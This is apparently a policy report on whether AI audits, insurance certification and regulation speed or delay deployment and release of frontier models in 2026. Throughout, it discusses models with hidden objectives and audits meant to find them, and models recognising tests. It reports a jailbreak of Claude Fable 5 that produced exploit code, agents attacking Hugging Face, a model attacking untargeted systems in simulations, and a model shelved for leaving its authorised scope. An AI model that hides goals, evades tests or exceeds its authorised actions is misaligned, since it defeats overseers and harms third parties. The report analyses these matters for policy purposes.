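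Very few of these firms can have relied on an independent audit that tested for deception, because at the start of 2026 audits of frontier developers went no further than Brundage and colleagues' level 1. The firms may well have had other assurance, such as their own trials, contracts or ordinary security certificates, but they went ahead without needing anyone to rule out a hidden objective. Most of them behaved like the bolder buyer in the decision model, whom an audit can only hold back.

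Lack of trust may still limit what firms let their agents do. Only 6% of the technology leaders in Kulp's article fully trusted agents to run essential business processes from end to end. Tinkoff and colleagues found that firms had scaled up agents most widely in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. A programmer can test an agent's code before anyone uses it, but a bank may never recover a payment that an agent wrongly released. The pattern therefore fits the advocates' view that high-stakes uses are waiting for assurance, but it also fits McKinsey's own explanation that firms scale up agents where they expect the most value.

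The standstill among smaller organisations also has two possible explanations. They may be waiting for audits, since they are likely to lack in-house experts, and Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help such buyers most. They may also have less work to hand over to an agent.

Audits would not remove some obstacles to adoption. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said that running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, and the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37% even as more firms scaled up. In The Information's survey of 281 of its readers, many said that their organisations had struggled to find uses for agents that would pay off soon. An audit raises the price of an agent without making it more useful. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents had also decided against buying some software because they could build it in-house with coding agents.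 A company that builds its own tool has no vendor to show it a certificate, although somebody could still audit the underlying model.

### Why insurers exclude AI, and how they cover it by accident

A buyer that is willing to use an agent may still want somebody else to pay if the agent fails. Insurers can therefore delay a deployment that the buyer's managers have approved.

Until recently many insurers covered AI without deciding to. Suppose the bank's agent wrongly freezes a company's account, and the company sues because it couldn't pay its staff. The bank's professional liability policy covers negligent service and doesn't mention AI, so the insurer may have to pay even though it didn't consider the agent when it set the price. The bank may not learn whether it is covered until it makes a claim. Cover that a policy neither expressly grants nor excludes is called "silent" cover. Regulation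 Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) compares it with the "silent cyber" losses that insurers discovered in their ordinary policies a decade ago.

Insurers have begun to specify whether their policies cover AI. In late 2025 two researchers writing for the brokerage Willis Towers Watson predicted that policies would soon address AI explicitly. According to a broker in Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026), some standard policies contained "absolute AI exclusions" by March 2026, which deny cover for any AI-related mishap. Specialist policies have also appeared, including one that Lloyd's of London introduced in 2025 for losses from AI hallucinations. One commercial property firm tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee but had to take out a special policy instead.

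Exclusions complicate the claim that audits speed up adoption. If the bank's insurer adds an exclusion, the bank loses cover it had been getting for free and may switch the agent off. If another insurer then offers cover to banks whose agents pass a test, the test lets the bank switch the agent back on. The test has sped up deployment since the exclusion, but the bank is only using the agent it already had the year before, and it now pays an extra premium.

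Insurers want test data because they have few past claims to use in setting prices. Suppose an insurer knows only that between 1% and 5% of agents like the bank's will cause a loss of €1 million in a given year. The expected loss per agent is then between €10,000 and €50,000. If the insurer charges everyone €30,000, the bank with the safest agent is overpaying and may go without cover, which leaves the insurer with the riskier customers. This is Akerlof's market for lemons with the insurer in the buyer's place, and a test that separates safer agents from riskier ones would help keep the market open.

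An insurer can accept an error rate of 3% if it knows the rate and can charge for it, whereas the bank's managers need the chance of a fault to fall below some threshold. Michael von Gablenz, who runs AI insurance at Munich Re, told Newsmax that no technical method can fully prevent a model from making errors. His company covers both developers and users of AI models. Armilla, a specialist insurer, tests a model for vulnerabilities and examines the client's risk management before agreeing to provide cover. It refuses to cover some uses, including medical diagnostics and mental health applications.

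Static benchmarks, the usual tests of AI models, are unsuited to underwriting, according to a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, summarised in Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*. Benchmarks measure accuracy on a controlled set of questions, whereas an insurer needs to know how often an agent will go wrong in a particular business and what each failure will cost. Gallagher Re also points out that developers now restrict access to some of their most capable models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, so many of the people who would assess them can't.

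Testing also does little about the risk that all the agents built on one model fail together. Suppose 1,000 banks each hold a policy that pays €1 million if their agent fails, and there is a 1% chance each year that all the agents fail together. The insurer's expected loss is €10 million a year, but in a year when the agents fail it must pay €1 billion. An audit that justified lowering the 1% to 0.2% would cut the expected loss to €2 million a year, but the insurer would still need to be able to pay €1 billion. A hidden objective in a widely used model could cause such a loss. Insurers that hold many policies on the same model and have not excluded this loss therefore have a stronger reason than any single bank to want audits for hidden objectives.

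It is uncertain how much of this risk insurers already carry. In July 2026 the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents, published *Underwriting the Agent Economy* with co-authors including researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The paper estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI lies in silent cover and is largely unpriced. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, lists cyber, general liability and company directors' liability cover among the policies where the exposure is concentrated.

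The figure is a poor guide to the size of the problem. Insurance written specifically for AI is still a small business, which the consultancy Deloitte expects to reach at most $4.8 billion in annual premiums by 2032. Because hardly anyone has a dedicated policy, nearly all of the exposure must fall under ordinary ones, whether it totals a few million dollars or many billions. The report estimates that, in the worst case, an AI catastrophe would cause about $100 billion in direct damage. It puts the wider economic loss in the trillions if insurers then withdrew cover, businesses lost interest in AI and investors left.

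*Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that some people in the industry think such warnings are overblown and part of a campaign to sell new insurance. The suspicion is reasonable, because AIUC gains customers if insurers exclude AI from their ordinary policies. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re raised similar concerns in a report co-written by someone who also sells AI insurance, the Armilla co-founder quoted in Captive International's *Lockton Re warns that AI is reshaping insured risks*. But the liability is real. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented, and a solar company is suing Google for at least $110 million over an allegedly defamatory AI summary.

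In the same coverage, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani says legal liability is slowing the spread of AI in big firms. He argues that businesses can't adopt AI until they know somebody has "quantified and managed" the risk. Taken literally, this is false, since 40% of large organisations are scaling up agents, and AIUC itself estimates that most of the insurance covering those agents comes from insurers who never priced the risk. It could still be true that large companies would use agents more widely if liability were clearer.

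### AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs policy

AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, is the fullest attempt so far to build confidence in AI agents through testing and then insure them. The company launched it in 2025 and presents it as the equivalent for agents of SOC 2, the security controls report that business customers commonly ask software vendors for. It has more than 50 requirements under six headings: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Testers put an agent through thousands of hostile scenarios modelled on real incidents, looking for hallucinations, data leaks, unauthorised actions, and vulnerability to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads.

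AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while a separate accredited auditor collects evidence about the vendor's practices and writes the report. The first such auditor was Schellman (2026), an established compliance firm. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the full audit takes place once a year.

In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, became the first company with an insurance policy based on the certificate. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) says that certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. Based on the results, "leading insurers" agreed to cover the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, for example when an agent gives a caller wrong information.

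The announcement says certification and insurance together create "the confidence businesses need to deploy agents", and Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, calls ElevenLabs the first company to prove that the model works at scale. The announcement reports that an agent passed and that insurers offered a policy. It doesn't name the insurers or give the premium, the limit on claims or the number of customers who have taken up the cover. It also doesn't mention any customer who had refused to deploy an agent and changed its mind because of the certificate. Businesses had already deployed over three million voice agents on ElevenLabs' platform, and its co-founder described adoption as accelerating. The certificate may have added to that growth, but the announcement doesn't show whether it did.

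AIUC gives a reason to expect audits to speed deployment. It states that over 95% of companies' AI pilots never reach deployment and that legal and security concerns are primary barriers, though it cites no source. It also says that Fortune 500 purchasing departments increasingly demand third-party validation. The security executive Lenny Zeltser is more cautious in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He writes that the clearest reason for a vendor to seek the certificate "would be buyers asking for it", then discusses what a vendor might gain without that demand.

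To measure the effect, someone would have to compare vendors that differ in little except the certificate. AIUC is well placed to compare the sales of agents that narrowly passed and narrowly failed, or to ask purchasing departments to record which products they turned down before certification and accepted afterwards. Simpler comparisons can mislead. The McKinsey trust survey, for example, found that organisations spending at least $25 million on responsible AI were far more likely to report large profits from AI. But organisations that spend that much are probably large and already committed to AI, so the spending may not have caused the profits.

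Buyers can also assume that the certificate covers more than it does. The standard does not define an agent, so each vendor can choose which product, tools and data to submit. This matters because 84% of business leaders have encountered products sold as agents that were really sophisticated chatbots, according to ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026). Zeltser advises buyers to check which version the auditor examined and to ask for the latest quarterly results. He also warns that a vendor can meet some judgement-based requirements under safety and society with documents alone.

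The published descriptions of AIUC-1 don't mention a search for hidden objectives. Its test scenarios could still expose one by chance if the objective led the agent to do something forbidden. A vendor that rents its model from another company may have neither the model's training data nor its activations, both of which auditors used to find hidden objectives in Anthropic's experiments.

More scenarios would not necessarily help either. If an agent completed 5,000 independent trials without a failure, which is more than AIUC claims for ElevenLabs, a statistician could say with 95% confidence that its failure rate was below about 0.06%, or six calls in 10,000. That is useful for hallucinations, and an insurer could price the risk. But the calculation assumes that the trials resemble the calls the agent will take in use. Hollinsworth and colleagues' test model steered customers towards Bird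 Labs only if its instructions described them as businesses, so 5,000 trials with private customers would not have revealed that goal.

### Whose money is at risk

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser cites the security commentator Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. A stricter test would mean fewer certificates and fewer policies to sell. The vendor being audited also chooses its own auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business, as credit rating agencies did before 2008.

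The founders reply that AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused damage, so it has a reason to test them properly. A rating agency had nothing comparable at stake when it misjudged a mortgage security. But the strength of AIUC's incentive depends on how much of each loss it bears. In its announcement, AIUC describes other insurers as offering the ElevenLabs policy but doesn't say how it divides the losses with them. If AIUC pays a tenth of each claim and keeps the whole certification fee, its incentive is much weaker than it sounds. The other insurers would then have a stronger reason to check AIUC's tests, and they may have the expertise and bargaining power to insist on doing so.

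The incentive is also limited to losses that the policy covers. If a certified agent misinforms callers every week, claims arrive quickly, and AIUC can tighten its tests or raise its prices. A concealed fault may produce no claims for years and then a loss far larger than AIUC could pay. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that the company had raised $40 million by September 2026. Losses beyond its resources or its policy limits would fall on others. The prospect of paying claims therefore gives AIUC good reason to test for the everyday failures that buyers name in surveys, but much less reason to look for hidden objectives.

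## Whether regulators' and developers' use of audits speeds or delays release

The bank can only buy an agent that a developer has released and no government has blocked. Developers and governments can use an audit in three ways. An audit is a condition of release if the developer may not release the model until the model has passed. It is a ground for permission if someone approves the release because of the audit and would otherwise have refused. It is only a report if the developer would have released the model on the same day whatever the auditor found.

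An audit's effect on release timing depends on what would have happened without it, as it did for the cautious and the bolder buyer. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and an audit takes six weeks. If the developer would otherwise have released the model at once, a law requiring the audit before release delays it by six weeks. If a ministry would otherwise have blocked the model until September but allows its release because of the audit, the audit brings the release forward by more than four months.

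### What a failed audit stops

None of the main public arrangements requires an outside body to approve a frontier model before release. They differ in what can happen after a bad result.

| Arrangement | Who assesses | What a bad result leads to |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Auditor hired by the company | The board committee should see that the fault is fixed; no penalty |
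| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Auditor hired by the developer | A published report with redactions; possibly a fine |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | State-approved auditors, if a company wants an audit | Nothing directly; it may matter in a lawsuit |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission or its chosen experts | The Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |
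| UK assurance policy | Private firms | Nothing |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Nothing under the order itself |

The Accord is the newest of these. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an external auditor or evaluator assess the same thing, and have an independent board committee oversee all this and get faults fixed. The heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

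Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls operate as intended, which is different from searching a model for hidden objectives. A company could pass with monitoring that works as designed but misses most hidden objectives.

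On 3 December, according to CNA, the companies agreed with the White House to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the January date too. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors would presumably check. Under the four layers, a company doesn't have to postpone a launch if its auditor objects the week before.

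The Accord's signatories want companies to develop the technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". In a post the next day, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the commitments should give people more confidence that each lab's technology will work as intended. This repeats the advocates' argument, although no auditor had started work when Zuckerberg wrote that people should have more confidence.

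Illinois has the only American law that requires third-party audits of AI developers. From 1 January 2028, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks, which are developers' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. The developer must publish the auditor's report but may redact trade secrets and security details, and the law gives the state no explicit right to see the unredacted version.

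A report of this kind could still affect releases under an earlier text of the bill, on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* page. That text requires a developer to comply with its own framework, which must explain how the developer reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy. If a developer committed in its framework to hold back any model above a certain danger threshold and then released one anyway, the auditor should report the breach, and the state could seek a fine. Illinois would in effect be enforcing the developer's own limit on releases, and it would have no limit to enforce if the developer had made no specific commitment.

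The fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the larger fine is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue. The audit is also annual, so a developer could release, sell and replace a model before that year's report appears.

The same text requires a developer to tell the state within 72 hours if a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A good deception detector running on a deployed model would therefore create legal duties for the developer. A developer without one would have less to report, so a law meant to bring problems to light also gives developers a reason not to use a detector.

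California regulates AI auditors but lets companies decide whether to hire them. SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system. AB 1405, signed at the same time according to CIO Dive, creates a register of AI auditors. Starting in 2029, unregistered auditors may not sell or conduct audits of compliance with state law, according to the June 2026 text on CalMatters. If few firms register, audits could become slower and more expensive, but a company in a hurry can release its system without one.

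SB 813 does give companies one reason to want an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is a modest version of the benefit Brundage and colleagues expect from having evidence of care on record. In the decision model, if such evidence cut the cautious buyer's possible loss from 49 to 40 times its gain, the buyer's tolerance would rise from 2% to 2.4%. That would matter only to a buyer already close to deploying. A plaintiff would presumably also want to show the court any unfavorable audit.

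The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator much more power. If the European Commission cannot get the information it needs about a general-purpose model, or suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine a developer that ignores the request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so a clean result gives them no new permission. An evaluation can end a deployment, and fear of one might make a developer more careful before release.

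The Act does set conditions for certain uses. If the bank let its agent decide who gets a loan, the agent would count as high-risk, and its provider would have to complete an assessment before putting it on the market. For this use, the Act lets the provider carry out the assessment itself, without an independent auditor.

British policy comes closest to the claim that audits speed adoption, because the government funds assurance for that purpose. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology presents independent assurance as a way to build the trust that wider use of AI depends on, and it announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 also supports evaluation to give deployers more confidence, as Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* explains. Both governments want audits to give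 buyers, rather than officials, grounds for approving AI systems. A subsidy can make such audits better and cheaper, but it will bring in many more buyers only if many were waiting for an audit, and the surveys of firms without AI suggest that most were not.

### Release decisions in 2026

The clearest example of an alignment test that stopped a release came from OpenAI's internal testing, not from an outside audit. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

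The decision supports one part of the advocates' claim. A gatekeeper saw a problem with a model's behaviour and waited, so a convincing solution would probably have brought the release forward. Wei Dai assumes the same of legible safety problems. But the gatekeeper was the developer, which needed a better-behaved model and a test that its own staff trusted. An independent auditor's approval would have added little, except perhaps to reassure OpenAI's board.

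Outside evaluations of other models came out around the time of release or after it. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, in the week of the launch, and its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched it. METR does this work partly to pilot arrangements for third-party evaluators, and it has no power to approve a release. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an attack on targets it had no instructions to touch in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reported these figures on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out the model.

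Nothing in these dates suggests that an outside finding changed the timing of a release. Evaluations may still have led to changes in the models, since developers often see results before the public does. In 2025, for example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new security weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Fixes that quick can make a release safer without delaying it, so a buyer can't tell from the launch date alone whether an evaluation led to improvements.

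A request from the US government made the first rollout of GPT-5.6 slower than OpenAI wanted. OpenAI agreed to start with "a small group of trusted partners" but said such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, set up a voluntary government review of models before release. It invites developers to give federal agencies access to models with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and says that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. A draft had proposed 90 days, and Trump put off signing it after industry pushback, according to an adviser quoted by PPC Land. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump said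 he didn't want to get in the way of the country's lead over China.

At least in Washington, then, people expected a review to delay release, and officials shortened it to a length that companies would accept. A thirty-day review need not delay release if the developer would have spent those days on its own final checks. Ten days after Trump signed the order, however, his administration took a model off the market by other means.

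### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which is very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break those safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

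On the evening of 12 June the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

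Anthropic repeated the tests and found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also described the abilities in the Amazon report as, by all accounts, not cutting-edge.

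Amazon's outside assessment outweighed all the favourable testing before launch, including some by the government, although it was not a third-party audit in this report's sense and concerned misuse rather than deception. This is partly because one example proves that a failure exists, even after thousands of hours of testing without a serious one. Judging how bad the failure was is harder, and there was no agreed scale for doing so. Anthropic argued that a rule requiring the recall of any model with one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all releases, since every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses.

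Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that, before the model returned, it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. That is the language of a licence, but the President had signed an order four weeks earlier that ruled out creating one.

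CAISI's testing is the closest example in 2026 of an outside assessment serving as grounds for permission. Its influence is impossible to determine because Anthropic was negotiating with the government at the same time. The company also promised government testers early access to future models, staff to work with them, and computing power for their research. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official quoted by CyberScoop, called the government's approach "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

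The testing may have shortened the suspension, but without the suspension Fable 5 would have been on sale throughout. Anthropic's customers lost access for 18 days, and the product they got back was slightly less useful because the new classifier more often blocks harmless requests during routine coding. An insurer's test has a similar effect when it restores cover the insurer had just excluded.

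The longer-term effect could be the opposite. A developer that has seen a rival's model withdrawn overnight has a new reason to let officials test early and to get their agreement in writing. Anthropic now wants a statute that would let the government block unsafe deployments through a transparent process, and a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. If it got both, the law would require an assessment before release. That assessment could also make a release less likely to be reversed, provided the government stood by its verdict, which it did not do in June.

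### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for months, with access close to that of its own staff. Dario Amodei proposed them for the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, and committed Anthropic to them regardless of what other developers did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Anthropic's arrangement with METR began the following month.

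The reported terms do not give METR a veto. If its staff found signs of a hidden objective a week before a launch, they could tell Anthropic and then the public, but Anthropic would decide whether to go ahead. Publication is still a real threat, because a company that released a model against a published warning would have to explain itself to customers, insurers and regulators, and after Fable 5 it could not rule out government intervention.

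Embedding could also save time. An outside team that first sees a model when it is finished either delays the launch or rushes its work, whereas a team that has followed the training for months already knows where the data are and can start looking for hidden objectives much earlier. But the embedded evaluator comes to depend on the company for more than access to its offices. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, METR used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to investigate how OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. METR did the work with a model from the same family as those that had taken part in the attack.

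### Aviation: a gate that the industry wanted

Brundage and colleagues cite the Air Commerce Act of 1926 as an example of safety rules helping an industry grow. Before the Act, an American could build an aircraft and sell seats on it without a federal licence. Afterwards, aircraft and pilots needed certificates for interstate commercial flights, and the Department of Commerce issued the first certificate for a type of aircraft in March 1927. This requirement was a condition of release in the strict sense, and industry leaders had asked for it.

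American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926 and about 173,000 in 1929. Advocates of certification would predict this growth, but certification was only one of several causes. A 1925 law had given private companies contracts to carry mail, which paid for routes that passengers alone could not support. The 1926 Act also provided for beacons and other navigation aids so that pilots could fly at night. Charles Lindbergh flew alone across the Atlantic in May 1927, and aircraft improved quickly. Nobody can isolate the effect of certification from three years of growth in one country. The best evidence that certification helped is that people with money at stake expected to gain from it.

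The authorities could also ground a type of aircraft that was already certified. In 1931 the wooden wing of a Fokker F-10 failed over Kansas, and the crash killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach. The government grounded the type for inspection, and airlines soon turned to metal aircraft. Passengers have more reason to trust a certificate if the government can revoke it, so grounding one type may have increased confidence in the others.

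### Drug approval: confidence against delay

Medicines offer better evidence, because economists have spent half a century debating the drawbacks of requiring approval before sale. Since 1962, US law has required manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug works, as well as that it is safe, before they can sell it. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new drugs per year fell by more than half after the change. Peltzman attributed the fall to the law and concluded that consumers had lost more from drugs that never reached the market than they had gained from being spared useless ones.

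Later work attributed less of the fall to the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules, and found that pharmaceutical research became less productive in both countries, but that the decline was larger in the United States. This suggests that the stricter American rules slowed innovation, but that something else slowed it too.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, argues the other side in *Reputation and Power* (2010) and in a theoretical paper with Justin Grimmer and Eric Lomazoff from the same year. Doctors and patients can't easily tell a good drug from a bad one, even after using it, because people recover or get worse for many reasons. If the market is full of useless drugs, a patient whose first prescription fails may reasonably give up on the whole class, including the drug that would have worked. A regulator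 that keeps the worst products out makes it sensible to try the rest. Each drug arrives later, but more people may take it. The cautious buyer in the decision model, who deploys only after a trusted audit, behaves the same way.

In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), Grennan and Town studied a similar trade-off for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold a narrowed artery open. Europe required much less testing of new stents than the United States did, so European doctors got them earlier but knew less about them. Using a model of how doctors chose between stents as they learned about their quality, Grennan and Town estimated that the American requirements were the best policy for total welfare in this market despite the delay, and that Europe would have gained from more testing. The result covers one product and depends on an economic model, but it shows that the information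 from required testing can justify a later release.

Regulators can make their reviews faster. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines for its decisions. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the quicker approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while at most about 56,000 were lost to drugs that later proved unsafe. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. Some of the speed therefore seems to have come from hastier decisions rather than from more staff. A 30-day window for testing an AI model would encourage the same haste, unless the testers have enough people to finish in time.

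### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Aircraft certificates and drug approvals could raise confidence because officials rejected some products. An AI audit does not give buyers the same assurance if the developer chose to have it and could have ignored the results. Under the Accord, a model with a bad audit can go on sale the same day as a model with a good one. Buyers could tell the two apart by reading both reports, but patients do not have to do this for drugs because regulators review them first.

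The FDA can also rely on better tests than AI regulators can. A randomised trial compares patients who receive a drug with patients who don't, and its result has a known margin of error. Audits for hidden objectives have no known margin of error, and the model can recognise that it is being tested, which a drug cannot do. Requiring AI systems to pass these audits before release would cause delays like those of drug approval but justify much less confidence in the approved systems. If buyers trusted those systems as much as approved drugs anyway, more faulty systems would come into use.

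Slow reviews are also a problem. The FDA aims to complete a standard review of a new drug about ten months after accepting the application. At that pace, a review of GPT-5.6 that began at its launch in June 2026 would finish in April 2027, but OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A drug's molecule stays the same for decades, so a long review can be worthwhile because the drug can be sold for many years. An AI model's developer would often have lost interest in it by the time a long review approved it. Regulators could approve the developer's methods instead of each model, which is roughly what the Illinois audits examine, but the bank would learn less from that approval about the specific agent it is considering.

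Patients bear most of the harm from a bad drug, so their willingness to take it is some evidence of whether drug approval is working. When a bank's AI agent wrongly freezes payments, shops and employees who never chose the agent lose money, so higher use of the agent would be weaker evidence that audits are working.

A drug company earns almost nothing from a new drug until the regulator approves it, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model for its own software and research as soon as the model finishes training. Requiring approval before public release would not restrict this internal use, so any hidden objective in the model could still affect that work.

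## Whether earlier deployment leads to more capable systems sooner

Suppose audits lead two hundred banks to deploy their AI agents a year earlier, as advocates of auditing hope. This could lead to more capable systems sooner if it brings in money for research, gives developers experience to learn from, or changes how much risk developers take to stay ahead of their rivals.

### Money from customers

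The banks pay fees, the developer spends some of the money on chips, and more computing power ("compute") makes a better model. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models the last step as p = BX^β, where X is the compute spent on performance, p is performance, and B and β are constants. If β is 0.5, 10% more compute gives about 5% more performance.

In August 2026 Reuters reported, from one unnamed source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. On 29 September Axios put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion, also from unnamed sources, but that figure is uncertain because an August report had said just over $40 billion. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in infrastructure in 2026, 77% more than the year before, though not all of that pays for AI research.

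Much of the money for developing new models comes from investors who expect future income. In late September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If investors will fund the next model because of what they expect AI to earn in 2030, a bank that buys an AI agent in 2026 instead of 2027 may change very little, because its fees partly replace money the developer would have raised anyway.

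A model by the economist Li Gan helps to turn extra compute into time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers a developer that starts with an AI able to automate machine learning engineering and finishes with one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. The developer's compute doubles every six months. It uses 50% for research into capabilities, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, and takes 18 months. With Gan's numbers filled in, a developer that devotes a share x to capability research takes

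T = 12 log₂(1 + 1.83√(0.5/x)) months.

Suppose audits raise a developer's revenue by 5%, from $70 billion to $73.5 billion, and serving the new customers costs half of the increase. The developer adds the remaining $1.75 billion to the $35 billion it was already spending on research compute. Its research compute grows by 5%, which has the same effect in the formula as raising x from 50% to 52.5%. This shortens the 18 months by about eight days.

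The eight-day estimate is rough, because the $35 billion is an invented figure and Gan's model describes a scenario. But even doubling the research compute would save less than four months, since in the formula quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research. An audit would have to open up a very large market for the added revenue to speed up research much.

Serving new customers uses chips that researchers also want. If the developer can't get more chips quickly, 5% more work for customers takes about 2.25 percentage points of its compute away from research. In Gan's formula, losing that share throughout delays the finish by about eight days. On these numbers, a surge in adoption could slow research at first by about as much as the money speeds it up later.

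Investors' expectations could matter more than fees. If audits convinced investors that banks, hospitals and ministries would eventually hand high-stakes work to AI, a developer could raise money now against many years of that income. This is probably the best argument that audits would speed up development by bringing in money, and Brundage and colleagues expect audits to encourage investment as well as deployment. However, OpenAI was able to seek a valuation of $1.4 trillion when audits in practice went no further than level 1, so worries about hidden objectives had evidently not kept investors away.

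### Who gets the money, and what they spend it on

More money for a developer can also pay for safety. In Jensen and colleagues' model, competing developers divide their compute between performance and safety. The odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are

s = A X_s^α p^(−θ),

where X_s is the compute spent on safety, α is how well safety improves with compute, and θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of c^(α−θβ).

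If α and β are both 0.5, doubling all spending improves the odds of avoiding a disaster by 19% when θ is 0.5, but worsens them by 16% when θ is 1.5, because safety can't keep up with performance. Jensen and colleagues find that when identical developers compete, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. Nobody has measured θ for hidden objectives.

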